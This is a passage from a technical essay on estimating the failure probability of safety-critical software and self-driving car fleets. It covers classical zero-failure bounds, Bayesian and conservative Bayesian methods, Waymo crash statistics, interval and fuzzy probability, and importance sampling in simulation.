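
These distances are minimums. A fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would have only a 9 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To demonstrate an improvement this small, analysts have to count the fleet's deaths and show that human drivers would be unlikely to have so few over the same distance.

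The difference in expected deaths must be large enough to distinguish from chance variation in the count. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43, a difference of 11. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 6.6 either way, the square root of 43. The difference grows in proportion to the distance driven, but chance variation grows only with the square root of the distance, so driving four times as far doubles the difference relative to the variation.

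Kalra and Paddock express this with a normal approximation. Let $H$ be the human rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's true rate. The distance required is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{H-\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. The first (1.645) sets the risk of approving a fleet that is no better than human drivers at 5 per cent. The second (0.842) gives a fleet that really is better an 80 per cent chance of passing. For a 20 per cent improvement the result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Because the difference $H-\lambda$ is squared in the denominator, a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

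The calculation treats the human fatality rate as known and fixed, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved. If it took decades of testing to show that a fleet's rate was below the 2013 figure, human drivers might by then be safer than the fleet.

### The chance of surviving another period

Many users would first ask how long the system will keep working, which a bound on the failure rate does not directly answer. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayes' theorem to answer this question for software that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing.

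They describe the tester's prior belief about the failure rate $\lambda$ with a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities that has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. The expected rate is $a/b$, so the prior works roughly like a memory of $a$ failures in $b$ hours. A further $t_0$ hours without a failure leave $a$ unchanged and raise $b$ to $b+t_0$. If $\lambda$ were known, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours would be $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the updated belief gives

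$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

To represent a tester with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treat every failure rate as equally plausible. This corresponds to $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0, and the formula shrinks to

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving the next 100 hours is 91 per cent, and its chance of surviving the next 10,000 is 9 per cent. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

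This result is compatible with the rule of three. Under the same prior, $\lambda$ has a 95 per cent probability of being below the confidence bound of $3/t_0$. A program with a failure rate at that bound would run for another $t_0$ hours without failure only 5 per cent of the time, while a much better program would almost always do so. The even chance is the average over all the programs that could have produced the clean record.

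Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior is unrealistic, since developers usually know something about their software. They therefore ask what a tester must believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one example that just meets this requirement ($a$ = 0.11, $b$ = 837.2), the tester gave the program a 45.8 per cent chance before the test. The 1,000 hours raised this only to 50 per cent, so nearly all the confidence came from the tester's prior.

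A developer's track record can supply such a prior, but it is also finite. If all of a company's $n$ earlier projects met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known about its chance of success, the probability that the next project will do so is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the new product still has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, requires only partial prior beliefs and gives the worst conclusion compatible with them.

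Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini show test data from a command and control system whose developers corrected the software after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them reduces the risk less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers can rule that out only by running the repaired program for a long time.

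### One failure in a billion flights

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993). They considered a flight system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years on average.

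Engineers make hardware very reliable by using redundant parts. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails with probability $p$ in a given hour and the failures are independent, the system fails in that hour with probability of about $3p^2$. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this is 3 in 100 million, far lower than any practical test could demonstrate.

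The formula's prediction then depends on the versions failing independently. If coincident failures really occurred once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often as the formula predicts, a year-long test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing none. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Experiments like this can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but a test short enough to carry out can't confirm it at the level of reliability an airliner needs.

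### Can deterministic software have a failure probability?

All these formulas treat failure as random. Daniels and Tudor object that software does not wear out or corrode. Given the same input and internal state, a program that fails once will fail every time, so in their view its reliability is either 1 or 0. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, also does not assign failure rates to software.

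The usual reply places the randomness in the inputs. Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which a program fails, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability of meeting input $x$ in use, as given by the operational profile. The failure probability is then

$$p = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x).$$

The set $F$ is fixed, and nothing inside the program is random. Suppose a car's software always misses a pedestrian in light below 5 lux, and one encounter in 200 is that dark. The software's failure probability is then 0.5 per cent per encounter, even though anyone with a light meter could predict each failure. Ladkin and Littlewood, to whom Daniels and Tudor are responding, make this argument. Butler and Finelli also say that software produces errors randomly because it receives random inputs from its surroundings. In this example, the uncertainty is aleatoric because the model leaves out the light level.

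Determinism alone therefore does not invalidate the statistics. Daniels and Tudor's stronger objection is that the probability of failure may change from one run to the next. Their first example is a program with a counter that goes up by one at each run. The program works correctly 65,535 times in a row, then gives a wrong answer when the counter returns to zero. Just before the run that was certain to fail, the rule of three would have put the probability of failure below 1 in 20,000.

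In their second example, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies in parallel would add many hours to the record, but no copy would reach the leap day sooner.

The counter's value affects the outcome, so in a broad sense it is part of the input. If testers started each run from a random value, every run would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of failure and the formula would apply. But they would have to know the counter existed, and a program may have thousands of such variables. The zero-failure bound covers faults the testers have never thought of, provided they choose trials in a way that gives those faults the same chance to appear as real use does.

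Daniels and Tudor recommend replacing failure rates with mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, backed by testing. They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but inferring anything from zero losses over a period of use relies on the sort of statistics they criticise. They also note that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. Proof against a specification removes implementation faults but not unsafe requirements, and passengers are exposed to both.

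### When trials are not alike

A car's failure probability can change whenever developers update its software. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify carrying the old evidence over. Under a strict reading, a car with monthly updates would restart from zero miles every month. Pooling the miles from all versions gives a large total, but it measures an average over past versions, and the newest one could be better or worse.

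Dependence between trials makes a record without failures look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose testers do their 1,000 van runs in 100 sessions of ten, and the road surface and light are so constant within a session that all ten runs have the same outcome. The testers then have only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Real repetitions usually fall somewhere between full independence and this complete dependence within sessions.

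Road fleets have the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2026 the robotaxi operator Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after its cars repeatedly drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but cars with the same software do not provide thousands of separate tests of how that software responds to a closed ramp, and miles on open roads provide little evidence about the fault.

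The third assumption is representativeness, meaning that the mix of test scenarios closely matches the operational profile. The car in the earlier example hits the pedestrian in 1 of 1,000 daylight encounters, but far more often at night. It has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 daylight runs without a collision, and if it did, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 0.3 per cent. With 40 per cent of its encounters at night, its true failure probability is 0.86 per cent, nearly three times that bound. More daylight runs would tighten the bound only on the daylight failure probability.

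Littlewood and Strigini warned that there was no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are approximations derived from the published percentages and differences.

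| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Even for the rarest outcome, with three crashes, the Poisson formula gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 7.8, less than a seventh of the 58 expected. The improvement is also far greater than the 20 per cent in the RAND example, so detecting it takes far fewer miles.

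Errors in the human benchmark are a more serious concern than chance. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure to account for the 32 per cent that drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent rather than 82 per cent. The company adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for time of day. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high, and none of these problems seems large enough to cause that.

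The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these five areas. They do not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted ones. The comparison also excludes motorways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

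Dividing the data quickly weakens the conclusions. The published table gives a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where the cars had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, one would expect only 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15 per cent chance of none. Los Angeles also had none, but one would expect about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Even in the pooled data, the results for some types of crash remain uncertain. The fleet had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, and Waymo does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

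Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for 2013. One death would raise it to 1.7. A proper comparison would also use the death rate on the streets where Waymo operates, which may differ from the national rate.

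The fall of about 95 per cent in the most severe category, which includes deaths, implies a similar fall in deaths only if the share of serious crashes that are fatal is about the same for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. That may well be true, but three crashes are too few to establish it.

With so few events, the definition of a failure can decide the result. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The crash happened after the cut-off date and outside the five areas, so it is not in the data above. A count of every fatal crash involving the company's cars would include this crash, but a count of deaths caused by the automated driver might not. In a test against the RAND benchmark, one extra death raises the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles.

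A large reduction in deaths could be detected fairly soon. A June update from Waymo (2026) put the fleet's total at more than 220 million miles up to the end of March, an increase of about 50 million in three months. At that pace, it would take more than fifty years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20 per cent improvement. But if the fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the RAND benchmark, a test over 578 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that the fleet was safer than human drivers. The fleet could reach that total in about a year and a half, though the result would be an average over all the software versions used along the way.

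## How can ignorance be included when data are few?

Even if a developer cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before launch, its engineers have reviewed the car's design, run simulations and perhaps added an independent system that brakes if the main software misses an obstacle. Bayes' theorem lets them combine what they know from this work, expressed as a prior, with a short test record. But when the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and two reasonable people can turn the same knowledge into very different priors.

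### Why the prior dominates

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe three assessors of a safety system that should fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Each assessor's prior is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. All three priors have a mean of 1 in 10,000 but spread the probability differently. The third assessor thinks the system is probably far better than required, with a small chance that it is much worse.

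Suppose the system then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. Standard updating gives these results:

| Assessor | Belief that the target is met, before the tests | The same belief after 10,000 clean demands | Expected failure probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 80% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Second | 63% | 86% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Third | 83% | 98% | 1 in 110,000 |

The assessors started with the same expected failure probability and saw the same tests, but the third's expected failure probability is now about a seventh of the first's.

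This happens because a record with no failures hardly distinguishes one good system from another. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would get through 10,000 demands without a failure 90 per cent of the time, and a system ten times better would do so 99 per cent of the time. After seeing such a record, an assessor would therefore judge the relative plausibility of these two systems much as they did before the tests. After 200 failures in a million demands, by contrast, the three estimates would agree to within 1 per cent.

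A supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem either. Someone who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible gives the system only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the target before any test. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to add no information of their own, gives it a 0.6 per cent chance. After 10,000 demands without a failure, these chances rise to 63 and 84 per cent respectively.

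### Searching for the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes the procedure. The assessor chooses the quantity to report, writes down the probability of the observed record, and states only those prior beliefs that the evidence can justify. Many prior distributions will fit these beliefs, so the assessor updates all of them and reports the least favourable answer. The method is a form of imprecise probability, which represents ignorance by a set of distributions instead of a single one.

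Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the procedure to road deaths. The claim is that a car's probability $p$ of a fatal crash per mile is at most some bound $b$, such as the human rate. The developers had a stricter engineering goal, $\epsilon$. The assessor's prior confidence that the car meets this goal is $\theta$. There is also a lower limit, $p_l$, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. In symbols, the stated beliefs are

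$$P(p \le \epsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(p \ge p_l) = 1.$$

These beliefs fix how much probability lies on each side of $\epsilon$ but not where it lies within that side. The worst prior places each side's probability where it most weakens the claim.

Take a record with no deaths. The share $\theta$ belongs at $\epsilon$ itself, the highest failure probability that still meets the goal, because a clean record is least likely there and so gives the good cars the least credit. The remaining share belongs just above $b$. A car there is unacceptable, but only barely, so it is more likely than any other unacceptable car to finish the test with a clean record. Any probability between $\epsilon$ and $b$ would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest possible confidence $c$ after $n$ miles without a death:

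$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For small probabilities, solving for the distance gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right].$$

Zhao and colleagues set $b$ to the human rate in the RAND report, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and suppose that the developers aimed for a car a hundred times safer. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The RAND method requires 275 million. If the prior confidence is 10 per cent, the distance rises to 476 million. By the same formula, a prior confidence of 50 per cent requires 273 million miles, close to the RAND figure.

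The saving therefore comes from the prior, and 90 per cent confidence before any road test that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption. The 69 million miles raise the assessor's worst-case confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the share of similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults. They expect such evidence to be available mainly for simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, and they say more research is needed on how to support sufficiently strong priors.

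The required distance grows without limit as $b$ approaches $\epsilon$. No amount of clean driving supports a claim stricter than $\epsilon$, because the stated beliefs allow for the possibility that every good car only just meets the goal.

The lower limit $p_l$ starts to matter once there has been a single death. The worst case now puts the good cars at $p_l$, because a car that almost never kills anyone is the least likely to have caused the death. Zhao and colleagues set $p_l$ at one death in a million billion miles. With that limit and 90 per cent prior confidence, the claim that needed 69 million miles without a death needs about 1.6 billion miles with one, compared with 435 million for the classical test. If $p_l$ were a thousand times higher, the requirement would fall to about 0.9 billion miles, although no feasible road test could distinguish between the two values of $p_l$.

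*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows how the method relates to ordinary Bayesian inference. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, fewer distributions fit the specification, and the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. An assessor with more evidence can therefore specify more of the prior and get a less pessimistic result.

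### When caution produces optimism

Assuming that unacceptable cars are very dangerous is cautious for some questions but not for others. If the assessor wants the expected number of deaths per mile, the worst prior gives these cars a high death rate. But reusing this prior to calculate confidence in a bound gives a result that is too optimistic. A very dangerous car would probably have killed someone early in the test, so even a short test without deaths seems to rule it out.

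In the example with 90 per cent prior confidence, suppose the car has driven one million miles without a death. The prior that gives the highest expected death rate puts the bad cars at about one death per million miles. An assessor who reused that prior would report 96 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The true worst case is 90.1 per cent, because one million miles is far too short a test to detect a car that is slightly worse than a human driver.

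Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. The assessor has to search for the worst prior again whenever the reported quantity changes, and has to confirm the result with a mathematical proof rather than intuition.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same paper offers a way to handle software updates, which under a strict reading reset the mileage count to zero. The assessor adds one more belief, the probability $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao suggest limiting $\varphi$ according to how often comparable changes have made a system less reliable.

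Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90 per cent prior confidence that it met the goal. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving to support the same claim. If that confidence, $\varphi$, is 99 per cent, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If $\varphi$ is 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million.

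The last figure is more than twice the distance that the old version needed because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new version. The assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. More driving of the old version does not always help. Past a certain point, its clean record is so long that it suggests the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

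### Doubting that the tests are independent

Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt the assumption, made so far, that each mile or demand is a separate piece of evidence. Their model adds one parameter, $\lambda$, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If $\lambda$ equals the failure probability, the tests are independent. If it is higher, successes and failures come in runs. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and a small failure probability, 1,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. With $\lambda$ at 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

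In the main example, the assessor gives a 5 per cent chance that successive outcomes are positively correlated and a 5 per cent chance that they are negatively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the worst-case confidence at first rises almost as fast as with independent tests, then levels off and falls towards zero.

A simplified case shows how good news can lower confidence. Suppose there are only three possibilities:

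- The system is good, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and the tests are independent. The prior probability is 60 per cent.
- The system is bad, with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tests are independent. The prior probability is 35 per cent.
- The system is equally bad, but all the tests share one outcome. The prior probability is 5 per cent.

After 10,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is good rises from 60 to 92 per cent, because a bad system with independent tests would almost certainly have failed by then. The probability then falls to 82 per cent after 100,000 clean tests and to 37 per cent after 300,000. Even a good system should have failed about three times in 300,000 tests, so the clean record is now easier to explain by a defect in the testing, such as demands that are too easy or a checker that does not register failures.

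The fall to zero depends on the prior allowing $\lambda$ to reach 1 and giving no probability to a system that never fails. Salako and Zhao report that allowing for a perfect system seems to bring the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one. Doubts about negative correlation had no visible effect. The engineers' best response to a suspiciously long clean record is to investigate the tests, for instance by introducing a failure on purpose and checking that the equipment registers it.

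### Building confidence through limited operation

Many operators introduce a system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculate how much confidence this practice justifies. They replace the claim about a failure probability with the claim that the system will get through its next $t$ demands without a mishap.

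The only prior belief they need is the probability $P_0$ that the system has no safety-relevant design fault at all and will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, it fails with some unknown probability $q$ per demand. After $T$ demands without a mishap, the chance of surviving another $t$ is at least

$$R = \min_{q}\; \frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{T+t}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1-q)^{T}}.$$

The worst $q$ is intermediate, because a system with a high $q$ would already have failed and one with a low $q$ is unlikely to fail soon.

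With $P_0$ at 90 per cent, the chance of no mishaps is at least 97 per cent over a future period as long as the past operation, and at least 94 per cent over one five times as long. Littlewood and Strigini's tester with no prior knowledge gave an even chance for the first period and would give 17 per cent for the second. Most of the difference comes from $P_0$, since a system with a 90 per cent chance of being faultless has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving any period, even before it has operated. With $P_0$ at 50 per cent, we can be 95 per cent confident of no mishaps only over a future period a fifth as long as the past operation.

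A growing fleet uses up its margin faster because each month contains more driving than the last. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and past operation justifies five times as much future driving, one year without a mishap covers only about the next 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

The method suits a few self-driving trucks in a mine, where a simple safety monitor could plausibly have no faults. Bishop and colleagues do not find this believable for a car on public roads, but they suggest that strong confidence in a very low failure probability could replace the assumption of no faults for short periods. A single mishap caused by the system proves that it had a fault, so the calculation no longer holds. They also point out that careful development can give false assurance, as with the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per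 flight of failing to start.

### Failure probabilities that vary with the road

A single failure probability per mile does not distinguish an empty road in sunshine from a busy street in heavy rain. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, uses a separate failure probability for each kind of road condition and another distribution for uncertainty about the operational profile, here the share of miles driven in each condition. Every accident-free mile improves the failure estimate for its own condition and provides evidence about the operational profile.

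In Popov's invented example, driving is divided into five conditions, and five cars each drive 100 new miles without an accident. The prior puts 10 per cent of driving in the most dangerous condition. One car drives 45 of its 100 miles there, which raises its estimated share of driving in that condition to 27.5 per cent. The car's expected accident probability falls in each condition, but its expected overall probability rises from 0.23 to 0.30 per cent per mile. A model with a single failure probability would have shown an improvement.

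Popov proposes that cars share their accident data while each keeps its own record of where it drives. With the fleet's 500 miles, the same car's expected accident probability is 0.26 per cent, still above the prior figure. A manufacturer could then warn the owner of one car that its pattern of use is unusually dangerous without recalling the whole fleet. Popov found no real accident records detailed enough to test the method. The model treats the failure probabilities in different conditions as independent, although a single software fault could affect several of them.

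*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), a keynote talk, uses the same example to criticise conservative Bayesian inference. The method's results were slightly more optimistic than those of the model with separate road conditions when there were no accidents, but with two accidents in 500 miles they were so pessimistic that Popov considers them of little use. The first criticism applies more to the model than to the search for the worst prior, because that search guarantees caution only among priors for one constant failure probability, and the guarantee no longer holds if the probability varies with the road. The second criticism is harder to answer, since the calculation above with one death shows the same abrupt change.

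### Strength, load and an uncertain mean

Structural engineers face the same choice between a full prior and weaker statements, but their ignorance concerns the inputs to a calculation. In the strength-and-load example from Li and colleagues, the mean strength is 50 and the mean load 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If these numbers are exact, the failure probability is

$$P_f = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{50-20}{\sqrt{10^2+4^2}}\right) = \Phi(-2.79) = 0.0027,$$

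where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$.

If the engineer knows only that the mean strength lies between 45 and 55, the formula gives a failure probability between about 0.0006 (at 55) and about 0.010 (at 45). The mean is uncertain by 10 per cent either way, but the failure probability varies seventeenfold because failure happens in the tail of the distribution, where probabilities are most sensitive to small shifts.

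For each level of strength, a probability box, or p-box, gives a lower and an upper bound on the chance of falling below that level. The chance that the strength is below 30, for example, lies between 0.6 and 6.7 per cent. If the engineer is confident that the distribution is normal and unsure only of its parameters, the p-box contains only normal distributions. Otherwise, it contains every distribution that fits between the bounds. Li and colleagues calculated both versions with all four parameters uncertain, and the more general one was only slightly wider.

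Fuzzy probability adds detail inside the bounds. The engineer grades each possible mean from 0 to 1 according to how well it fits the available knowledge. Here the best value, 50, is graded 1, and the limits, 45 and 55, are graded 0. These grades are not probabilities. Each grade defines an interval of means that narrows as the grade rises, and the engineer calculates a range of failure probabilities for each interval.

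The result shows whether better information about the inputs would be useful. More measurements could change the decision if the upper bound on the failure probability falls quickly as the intervals narrow. If the bound hardly changes, an engineer who cares only about that bound has little reason to take more measurements.

The third option, a hierarchical Bayesian model, puts a probability distribution on the mean strength. To match the interval, this distribution could be normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.5, which puts 95 per cent of the probability between about 45 and 55. The average failure probability is then 0.0033, compared with 0.0027 for an exactly known mean. In the hierarchical example that Li and colleagues calculated, the parameters vary much more widely than in their p-box, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

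The methods differ most when new data arrive. Suppose the engineer tests five specimens and finds an average strength of 43.6, as in the measurements from Li and colleagues:

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Failure probability before the tests | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-box | Bounds of 45 and 55 on the mean strength | 0.0006 to 0.010 | No built-in rule for updating |
| Fuzzy probability | The same bounds and a grade for each value between them | 0.0006 to 0.010 at grade 0; 0.0013 to 0.0053 at grade 0.5; 0.0027 at grade 1 | No built-in rule for updating |
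| Hierarchical model | A probability distribution for the mean strength | Average 0.0033; 95% range 0.0006 to 0.010 | Average 0.0048; 95% range 0.0012 to 0.012 |

Bayes' theorem shifts the hierarchical model's expected mean strength from 50 to 48.5. An engineer with a p-box has to decide how to handle the observed average of 43.6, which lies below the lower bound of 45. The average of five specimens typically varies by about 4.5 either way, so 43.6 does not disprove a true mean of 45, but it is a good reason to reconsider the bound.

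Intervals and distributions also give different results when several inputs are uncertain. In their p-box, Li and colleagues let mean strength vary from 45 to 55, with a standard deviation of 9 to 11, and mean load from 18 to 22, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5. The failure probability then ranges from about 0.00005 to 0.028, which they consider too wide to be of much use. The upper end requires all four parameters to take their worst values together. If each parameter instead has an independent normal distribution with 95 per cent of its probability inside the same interval, the 95 per cent range for the failure probability is roughly 0.0004 to 0.013, because four bad values rarely coincide.

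The more reasonable range depends on where the errors come from. Four separate laboratories are unlikely to all be wrong in the unfavourable direction. But if all four estimates come from the same misinterpreted records, the errors may well coincide, and treating them as independent will understate the risk. An engineer can use a p-box without knowing whether the errors are independent.

### A single probability or a range

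Bayesians who favour a single number point out that a decision usually needs one. Suppose a collapse would cost £10 million, and strengthening the structure would remove the risk for £50,000. Strengthening is then worth the money if the failure probability is above 0.005. With the average of 0.0033 from before the tests, the expected loss is £33,000, so the owner can leave the structure as it is. The interval from 0.0006 to 0.010 gives an expected loss between about £6,000 and £100,000, which could be below or above the cost of strengthening. The owner therefore needs a further rule, such as always planning for the upper end, and would then pay to guard against a possibility that may be very unlikely.

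For software, Bishop and colleagues also favour a single figure, the probability of completing the planned period of operation without a mishap. A bound on the failure rate can be needlessly pessimistic, because using it means assuming that the system fails at that rate even when it is very probably faultless.

A single number doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence, which is the argument for reporting a range. The average of 0.0033 depends on a normal distribution for the mean strength, which the engineer chose because it matched two limits. A range also matters when many structures share the same unknown, as cars in a fleet do. For 1,000 structures built from one type of steel, the average gives about three expected collapses, but the true expected number could be anywhere from less than one to about ten.

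Setting a range also takes judgement. If the engineer had set the lower limit at 43 instead of 45, the highest failure probability would be 0.016 instead of 0.010. A Bayesian can also report the whole distribution of failure probabilities, including its extremes, alongside the average. The disagreement is therefore about whether the evidence justifies weighting some values in the range more than others. Leaving out justified weights wastes information, but after a handful of tests the engineer would often have to invent the weights, and reporting only the range is then more honest.

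When engineers are unsure which method to use for a critical decision, Li and colleagues advise them to apply several and compare the resulting decisions. Here, using the average would mean leaving the structure alone, while using the upper end of the range would mean strengthening it, so the decision depends on the assumed weights. In that case, testing more specimens may be easier than settling the weights. If 100 specimens had an average strength of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean would run from about 48 to 52. The highest failure probability in that interval is 0.0046, so both approaches would then lead to leaving the structure alone.

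## Can simulation and targeted tests replace missing data?

A carmaker can't gather more evidence as easily as an engineer can test another hundred steel specimens, because real driving is slow and mostly uneventful. In a simulator, testers can run thousands of encounters overnight and concentrate on the dangerous ones. They then have to convert the results of these selected tests into a failure probability for ordinary driving.

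### Testing dangerous cases more often

Suppose that in 1 per cent of van encounters the pedestrian steps out less than 10 metres ahead of the car. Suppose also that the car hits the pedestrian in 1 in 10 of these close encounters and in 1 in 100,000 of the others. Its overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.101 per cent. Testers who simulate 1,000 encounters in the real proportions can expect about one collision and have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none.

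With importance sampling, testers run dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then correct for this by weighting each result by the ratio of the case's real probability to its probability in the test. If half the runs are close encounters, each close encounter has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 1,000 runs the testers can expect about 50 collisions, almost certainly all in close encounters. The estimated collision probability is then 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1 per cent.

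In general, let $Q(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the operational profile and $T(x)$ its probability in the test. With $f(x)$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{Q(x_i)}{T(x_i)}\, f(x_i).$$

A case that appears ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight, so the estimate is right on average. It is also more precise, and in the van example the standard error after 1,000 runs falls from 0.10 to 0.02 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 26,000 runs to be as precise.

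A poor choice of test cases can make the estimate worse. In the example, one collision in an ordinary encounter would count as much as 99 in close encounters and would triple the estimate. If the testers made 99.9 per cent of the runs close encounters, the weight of an ordinary encounter would rise to 990. With 1,000 runs, a single collision in an ordinary encounter would then raise the estimate to about 99 per cent.

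### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

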